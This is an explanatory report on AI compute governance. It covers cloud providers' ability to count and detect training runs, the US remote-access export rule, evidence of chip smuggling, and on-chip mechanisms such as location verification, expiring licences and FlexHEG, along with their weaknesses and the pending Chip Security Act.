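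Anthropic has announced that it applies its ASL-3 protections, but ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale, and the shared number doesn't make it equivalent to SL3. To relate the two levels, a reader has to compare the attackers and measures listed for each. Taking part in the SL5 Task Force doesn't show that a company has reached a particular level either. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but Thiergart and colleagues warn there that being named doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the document.

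Outside confirmation would need someone with the authority to inspect. Under version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager can approve its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such approval gives meaningful assurance. It probably gives little, because the officer works for a company that wants to start using the building. A RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals identifies verification and enforcement as two of the four elements that make such rules work. AI security has detailed draft requirements but so far largely lacks both.

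## Deciding who may rent AI compute

The components that protect one tenant from another also give the provider control over every tenant. A customer can't start a rented server, attach a drive or send data out of the building without going through the provider's equipment, such as AWS's Nitro cards. A provider can therefore link every machine to an account, count the hours it runs, cap the number of chips or the network speed, and cut the account off.

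A tenant can't avoid these controls by renting a bare-metal server, because the cards are separate computers. Confidential computing doesn't block the controls either, because a hypervisor can still stop a virtual machine whose memory it can't read. But cutting a customer off only stops further computation. A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour and copies it elsewhere loses at most an hour of training, and can continue with another provider.

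The hardware enforces decisions about accounts, and an account is little more than a login and a way to pay. Limiting an account to 500 GPUs is easy, but applying the same limit to a company also requires the provider to know which accounts belong to that company, which the hardware cannot determine. If a banned company rents through a subsidiary with a different name, it gets the same service as any other customer.

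### What a provider can measure

A provider can learn a fair amount about a customer's work without reading any of its data.

| Measurement | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and model of accelerators | The most operations per second the customer could perform | How much of that capacity the customer uses |
| Hours rented | The most operations the customer could have performed in total | Whether they went into one model or many |
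| Power | How hard the chips are working, and often at what kind of task | Which model they are working on |
| Traffic between servers | Whether the servers are working together | Whether they are training, since large models also exchange data when answering users |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Whether the customer is serving many users or moving large files | What the data contain |

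The first two measurements are enough for a rough estimate of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the training program uses 40% of that capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

This is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Until January 2025, a US order required developers to report training runs above a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The same cluster would need about 289 days to perform that many.

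The provider's records contain every number in the calculation except the 40%. At 20% the total would be 5.2 × 10^24, and at 60% it would be 1.6 × 10^25, so the provider can't tell from the records alone which side of the EU's line this customer is on. It can rule customers out much more reliably. Even at full speed, 3,000 of these accelerators could perform only 7.8 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, which is below the line. The provider has to use the chip's speed for the right number format, because many accelerators are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

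### Telling training from other work

A company could also use 10^25 operations to answer users' questions, which wouldn't count towards a training threshold. Researchers have therefore tried to identify training from outside signals.

Training repeats a recognisable cycle. The forward pass runs a batch of data through the model, the backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and an update step then adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second.

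*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cables and found that the weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, probably because the GPU is then waiting for memory and draws less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for a once-a-second rhythm in simulated data on a whole data centre's power supply.

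| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | At least 2 |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | Simulated power readings |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | Detects at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms |
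| Hardest disguise | Detects 43–87% | Detects 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Misses up to 73% of five-minute periods, but catches at least 87% of runs within a day |

When few jobs are training, a classifier with 98% accuracy can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If 200 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were training, it would flag about 198 of them along with about 300 other jobs. The provider should therefore apply it only to customers with enough chips and hours to approach a threshold. Repeated checks also add false alarms. If each five-minute check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a data centre that never trained anything would set off about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this problem by combining a day's readings, and their 87% figure is based on a limit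 of one false alarm per thousand runs.

Disguising training is possible but expensive. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The only method that defeated Kimpson and colleagues' detector needed 93–267% more computation to train a small model to the same standard. A customer who would have to pay for that much extra computation may instead look for a provider that monitors less closely.

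The whole-facility method suits a government watching a data centre better than a provider watching its tenants. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power. A tenant renting a tenth of the building would be much harder to detect, though the provider could put separate meters on that tenant's racks. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector, which nobody has yet tested on a real cluster.

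Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference might become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, partly because developers now improve models' answers by using more computation during inference. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further because the model generates large numbers of answers during training.

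### When the provider has promised not to look

Confidential computing also hides work that the provider might be obliged to report. The provider can still take measurements from outside the virtual machine, but it can't look inside to check what it infers from them.

It probably also loses its most convenient source of evidence, the GPU's counters, because NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. They call for a protected way to read the counters, a signed connection to whoever checks them, and attestation of the monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that could indicate how heavily a GPU is in use without relying on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

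A power meter owned by the provider seems the best fit for a confidential machine, because the customer can't alter its readings without altering the work itself. But the meter should take readings at a low rate. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models and to reconstruct users' text, so a provider that recorded every GPU's current 10 million times a second could end up with data worth stealing. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so the provider could discard most of that detail immediately.

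### Proving one fact about a workload

The customer could instead prove something specific about its work and keep the rest secret. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that confidential computing could support such proofs, and that meters on the chip could record clock cycles or other signs of activity. A simple version might work like this:

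1. The customer and the provider agree on a small accounting program, and both check its source code.
2. The customer runs it inside the confidential virtual machine, where it counts the operations that the accelerators perform.
3. At the end, the hardware signs a statement containing the count and the hash of the accounting program.
4. The provider checks the signature. It learns the number of operations but nothing about the model or the training data.

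The physical attacks on encrypted memory are less of a worry here than for the owner of model weights, because the customer is the one with a reason to cheat and can't get into the data centre to fit an interposer.

Splitting training across jobs is a bigger problem. A customer could train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, save a checkpoint, and start a second job from it with another 6 × 10^24. Both signed counts would be accurate and below the EU's threshold, although the model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total. For a regulator to link the jobs and add their counts, each statement would also need hashes of the weights at the start and end of the job. The customer could evade this check by changing a single weight between jobs, unless the rules required a signed record for every set of starting weights.

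O'Gara and colleagues also mention "training transcripts", in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector could use them to check the developer's account of the run, but anyone who stole a transcript would get several versions of the weights.

### Whether providers should have to check

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers should have a formal role in AI regulation. Providers could supply security, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce rules. The argument is attractive because providers already do much of this for commercial reasons. They know how many chips each account uses because they bill for them, and they can stop a job within minutes, whereas a regulator might need months to get a court order.

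Privacy is the most obvious objection, but how serious it is depends on what providers have to collect. The number of GPUs a company rents is ordinary billing information. Its training data and prompts are far more sensitive, but a provider can estimate the size of a training run without them. Most of the objection would therefore be met if providers had to record only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours used, but not if they had to inspect content, which would also be incompatible with confidential computing.

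Some checks also take more resources than others. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading a GPU's basic counters had no measurable effect on its speed. They contrast this with an earlier method based on detailed profiling, which added 1,200–5,300% to running time. Finding out who owns a customer takes staff and lawyers instead of processor time, and would be harder for a small provider than for AWS. Checking only customers above a high threshold would reduce the work, because few rent hundreds of top accelerators at once.

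A provider can fairly easily detect a customer who splits a training run across several of its accounts. If ten accounts with 1,000 accelerators each are training one model, their servers have to exchange data, and the provider can see that traffic. If the customer uses ten providers instead, each sees about a tenth of the total and has no reason to report it. Communication between distant sites would slow the training, but a regulator would need to combine the providers' records to notice the split.

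Shell companies are harder to deal with. A provider can demand a certificate of incorporation and the names of the owners, but a determined buyer can use a company that exists only on paper, with a director who follows the buyer's instructions. The provider would need investigators, or help from governments and banks, to find the real customer.

The objection that customers will move abroad has already proved partly right. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the largest importers of AI chips from the early 2020s, as the United States tightened its limits on selling the chips to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips, but apparently they could legally rent them in those countries. A duty that applied only to providers in one country would probably also push customers abroad.

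### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to cover this kind of rental. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

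The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for the bit length of the numbers processed. That equals about 750 NVIDIA H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% use, 750 of these chips would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore affects customers well below the scale of the largest training runs, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low".

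A data centre can count 750 chips from its own records. The difficult part of the rule is identifying the customers, and it anticipates several of the usual evasions:

- Capacity at separate data centres counts together if they work as a single pool, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
- The limit includes computing power that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, such as a firm elsewhere that trains a model for it.
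- Suppliers have to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. By Holland & Knight's reading, a supplier whose customer can't or won't provide this is presumed to know of a violation.
- The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has, if it later begins renting them to restricted companies. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

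One exemption lets data centres provide computing power that is used only for systems that recommend products or content, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Counting chips can't confirm that a customer is using them this way. Neither can a classifier that only separates training from inference, since recommendation systems and chatbots both perform inference. The data centre may therefore have to rely on the customer's word.

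The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without the new law.

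BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It argues that an existing ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China covers any data centre where a China-based company uses more than half of the computing power. NVIDIA has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A 50% limit is easy to check in one building, but in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs it permits rentals of 50,000 GPUs, more than 60 times the new limit.

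The new control covers chips that leave the United States, so it doesn't seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips located in the country. A general customer-identification rule would help close this gap. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office a year later. American providers may still check customers' identities for other reasons, such as sanctions and fraud.

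### Rules in other countries

American conditions apply to many foreign providers because the chips contain American technology. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company and the supplier files monthly reports. An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, allows some chips to be exported to China, but only if the buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A company in China would therefore have to enforce an American restriction on other users there, and BIS would have trouble confirming that it did.

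The EU's threshold imposes duties on the model's developer and doesn't oblige the cloud provider to count operations. Malaysia is moving closer to overseeing data centres directly. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government could use those figures to estimate the maximum computation each site could perform, but not to identify who was renting it. An operator might also understate the figures. The government could check the power figure with its own meter on the incoming cable, as Kimpson and colleagues propose, but it would have to send inspectors to count the chips.

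## Limits enforced by the AI chip itself

Rules on renting compute work only if the data centre's operator applies them, and a smuggler who buys the chips won't apply them. Researchers have therefore proposed moving some enforcement into the accelerator, which could show where it is, stop or slow down without a current licence, or sign a record of its work. The proposals mostly reuse parts that already protect cloud servers, but in this case the person holding the chip has a reason to defeat them.

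### The evidence of smuggling

In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts this with a Financial Times finding that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months. US prosecutors have since accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of a scheme worth about $2.5 billion, according to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian news report. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes another case, in which 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 67,000 chips.

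These are allegations and press investigations, and outsiders have traced a much smaller trade in detail. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, followed $13.4 million of NVIDIA GPUs along Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, but the purchases don't prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

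Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true of China as a whole, but a single large shipment could still supply a serious training run, since 10,000 top accelerators can perform about 10^25 operations in a month.

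Ordinary inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how the Super Micro defendants allegedly deceived inspectors by replacing servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas carrying manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. This is a strong argument for involving the chip in the check, because a replica can't sign a message with a real chip's key.

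### What current chips already contain

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington research organisation CNAS, set out an influential design in which every high-performance data-centre chip would include a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a current operating licence. If either check failed, the chip would not run.

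| Part | Purpose in a cloud server | Purpose under the proposals | Current AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity key | Exposes a fake chip | Shows which chip answered | Present in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell |
| Signed firmware | Keeps out an intruder's code | Stops the owner from removing a rule | Present in both |
| Rollback protection | Keeps out old versions with known flaws | Stops the owner from returning to a version without the rule | Present in Google's Titan; a regulator would need to confirm it for each accelerator |
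| Attestation | Lets a customer check a rented machine | Lets a regulator check an exported chip | Present in both NVIDIA generations |
| Tamper protection | Supplements the data centre's guards | Replaces them | Covers only basic attacks |

CNAS warned that commercial security features aren't usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. It suggested that, until then, a firmware update could add a simple licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling.

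### Timing a chip's reply

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed it as a way to find missing chips and direct investigators. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip:

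maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 150 km of the landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 100 km. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, about 2,600 km from Hong Kong. If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply within 5 ms, the chip is at most 750 km away, so it can't be in Hong Kong.

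An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use private fibre to make a distant chip seem closer. This works if the distance from a landmark is calculated from the usual delays on internet routes, but not if it is calculated from the speed of light. Using the speed of light is safer, but it gives larger circles and so requires more landmarks.

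*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested the timing part on rented machines, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. The measurements placed an NVIDIA B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, which corresponds to 79 km in fibre. An older V100 had fewer measuring devices nearby, and the measurements could place it only within 270 km.

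Location estimates are much less precise when the landmarks are far away. When Alpay and Alpay measured from a server in Sofia to 30 landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and they couldn't exclude Reykjavik. The landmarks' positions need checking too. In the B200 test, one of the 169 devices reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, and they discarded it.

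The replies in this test came from an open network port on the server, not from the GPU, so the timings show where the server was connected. A check on exported chips needs a reply signed by the chip itself. Researchers have demonstrated this on the H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

The method is cheap because it needs no new hardware. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year, enough for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. These costs are trivial for a manufacturer of NVIDIA's size.

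### Decoys, silence and fingerprints

The most damaging attack is to extract the chip's identity key. The owner could then move the chip to another country and leave an ordinary computer near the landmark to sign the replies. An attacker who takes over a landmark could also falsify the timings.

A smuggler may not need either attack, because a chip can't respond while it is in a shipping crate or switched off. The regulator would have to decide which unresponsive chips are suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. If 2,000 stopped responding at once, the regulator would have good reason to send an inspector, but the chips might already be abroad.

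Honest owners who run an SL5 Network can't answer either, because it has no outside connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists compatibility with such isolated sites as an open question. A developer that follows the strictest advice on protecting model weights would therefore need inspections instead.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes parts of the GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. A random seed changes the race each time, so an owner can't replay an old result. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, they matched a single run to the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

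Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a serious problem for measuring distance. An owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km if the signal travels through fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge this weakness in general terms. They still have to show that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, change temperature and travel. Their method currently looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it remotely.

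### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA developed its own version as optional software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software estimates a chip's position from delays in communication with servers that NVIDIA runs. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

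The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid lists support for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but lists cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A report about an H100, a Hopper chip, therefore seems reliable only if the owner has not altered the data.

Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. NVIDIA has since reportedly begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they want official partner status. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the software for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and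 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA also planned to check customers' sites after delivery.

NVIDIA hasn't disclosed penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The threat of losing future supplies should matter to a cloud company that wants NVIDIA's next generation of chips, but it matters little to a shell company that takes one delivery and disappears.

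### Licences that run out

Location software can tell a regulator that a chip has moved, but the chip continues to work. An operating licence would change that. CNAS compares it to the keys that unlock paid software, and a simple version might work like this:

1. The chip's security module generates a random number, signs it and sends it to the licence issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator.
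2. The issuer checks its records for that chip. If it finds no problem, it signs a licence that contains the random number and an expiry limit.
3. The module checks the signature and the number, then lets the chip run at full speed.
4. When the licence expires, the module stops or slows the chip until it receives a new one.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Telling when a licence has expired is harder, because the owner controls the chip's power and could interfere with its clock. The module could count the chip's working cycles instead of days. It could also discard the random number whenever the chip loses power, so the owner can't reset the count by restarting the chip.

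The issuer has to choose how long each licence lasts. If 10,000 smuggled accelerators had fresh 30-day licences, they could still perform about 10^25 operations before stopping, enough to cross the EU's threshold. Daily licences would cut that to about 3.5 × 10^23, but if the issuer's servers failed for more than a day, every chip that depended on them would stop.

An owner could defeat the licence by tampering with the circuit that checks it, much as Meijer and van Gastel bypassed a drive's password check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for current authorisation, so that disabling one wouldn't unlock the whole chip. This requires a new chip design. The same researchers' earlier firmware version would use existing security hardware and be quicker to deploy, but it would be easier to attack.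 Spreading the blocks also wouldn't help if someone stole the issuer's signing key, because every block would accept a licence forged with it.

A fully isolated data centre could still use licences, because they are small signed files that staff could carry in by hand. A related restriction would cap the number of accelerators that can connect to one another, so an owner could use them separately but not combine them for a large training run.

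### Signed reports and the guarantee processor

Enforcing a rule about training requires evidence of what a chip did. The attestation in current NVIDIA GPUs doesn't include a count of the operations they have performed. To produce a signed report of its workload, a chip would need counters that its owner can't alter, protected code to interpret them, and a key to sign the result.

Unlike a tenant reporting to a cloud provider, the chip's owner can attach equipment to the memory or try to extract the signing key.

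Accurate reports can also be incomplete. An owner of 10,000 accelerators could submit reports for 9,000 of them and use the other 1,000 to perform 10^25 operations in about ten months. The regulator therefore needs a reliable list of who owns which chips, and CNAS includes ownership tracking among its requirements.

The most ambitious proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, set out in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor to the device to produce verifiable claims about what the accelerator has done and will do. Two countries could, for example, agree on a limit for training runs and each rely on the processors in the other's data centres to enforce it.

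This design depends on physical protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the accelerator and the secure processor, and the chip could destroy itself if someone tried to break in. The paper estimates that devices for location checks alone would take one to two years to develop, then another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

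FlexHEG could also reveal less than ordinary location software. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device could confirm that it is in a permitted area without giving its position. It could also delay its replies until they are only just fast enough to prove this. For instance, adding 5 ms at fibre speed would extend the radius of the circle in which the device could be by 500 km.

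Workload reports are much further from use than location checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND, 2025) says on-chip mechanisms offer the most transparency of any method it considers, because other methods have to infer a chip's behaviour from outside. But it also finds "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", some of them inherent in high-performance chips.

### When the owner is the attacker

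Google reportedly tracks its own TPUs across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Google wants the tracking to work, and its guards and technicians help to keep it reliable. An owner who has smuggled a chip wants to avoid being tracked and can tell its own technicians to defeat the system, with unlimited time and spare chips to practise on.

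CNAS distinguishes three settings according to how hostile the owner is. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Setting | Example | Protection that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | A cloud company that might neglect its paperwork | Existing chip features and a firmware update |
| Covertly adversarial | A reseller that cheats but still has to admit inspectors | Enclosures that show signs of tampering, with occasional inspections |
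| Openly adversarial | A state that refuses inspections | Chips that resist tampering without any inspections |

Current accelerators suit only the first setting. Tee and Happel say that laboratory tools, such as ion beams and laser microscopes, might extract a key from an accelerator.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that checks in software or firmware are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large-scale smuggling, because smugglers would have to falsify the locations of thousands of chips. This is persuasive if each chip has to be attacked separately. A laboratory that extracted one key a day would need 27 years for 10,000 chips. But if someone found a firmware flaw that let them remove the check, the same method could work on all of the chips. Forcing owners to install updates would help only with chips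 that the manufacturer can still reach.

Location checks can still be useful despite some cheating, because their main purpose is to help inspectors decide where to look. Licences and workload reports must be more reliable. If a state secretly breaks a licence scheme, regulators may wrongly believe that thousands of chips have stopped.

### Back doors and kill switches

China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about possible back doors in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and argued against adding them. Transformer points out that locating a chip by timing its reply doesn't require a back door or a kill switch. A landmark can estimate the chip's location but can't read its data or turn it off.

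The security objection is much stronger against licences. Whoever controls the issuer's signing key could shut down data centres around the world, so the issuer would become an obvious target for hackers and for governments with a grievance. Storm-0558 used one stolen signing key to breach even a company as experienced as Microsoft. Requiring several organisations to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also mentions a form of licensing that lets the verifying party see what is happening but not veto it.

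Location checks create smaller targets for attackers. For example, an attacker could flood the landmarks with traffic and make compliant chips appear unresponsive. The damage is limited if a missed response only leads to an inquiry, but if it automatically triggers a penalty, the attacker could use it to disrupt someone else's business.

NVIDIA also worries that foreign customers may not distinguish a tracker from a back door, and that some may choose Huawei instead. Good technical design can't entirely remove that risk, because customers abroad still have to trust firmware that an American company signs. But NVIDIA's customers already trust such firmware, so a location check requires less additional trust than a licence would.

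### The Chip Security Act

US legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Infobae reports that NVIDIA didn't confirm this.

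In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last legislator whose approval it needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chip makers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

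That wording allows weak compliance. Infobae lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chip as acceptable methods. The signals would be the hardest of the three to evade, and a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found they were also the cheapest. If the Commerce Department accepts sworn statements alone, the law may change little, because a smuggler can lie in a statement as easily as on an export form.

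*The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supporting the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes provides only that the Act does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and a later law could require one.

Foster plans to propose such a law in 2027. His bill would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. To make that work against smugglers, chip makers would first need the tamper protection that CNAS called for in 2024.
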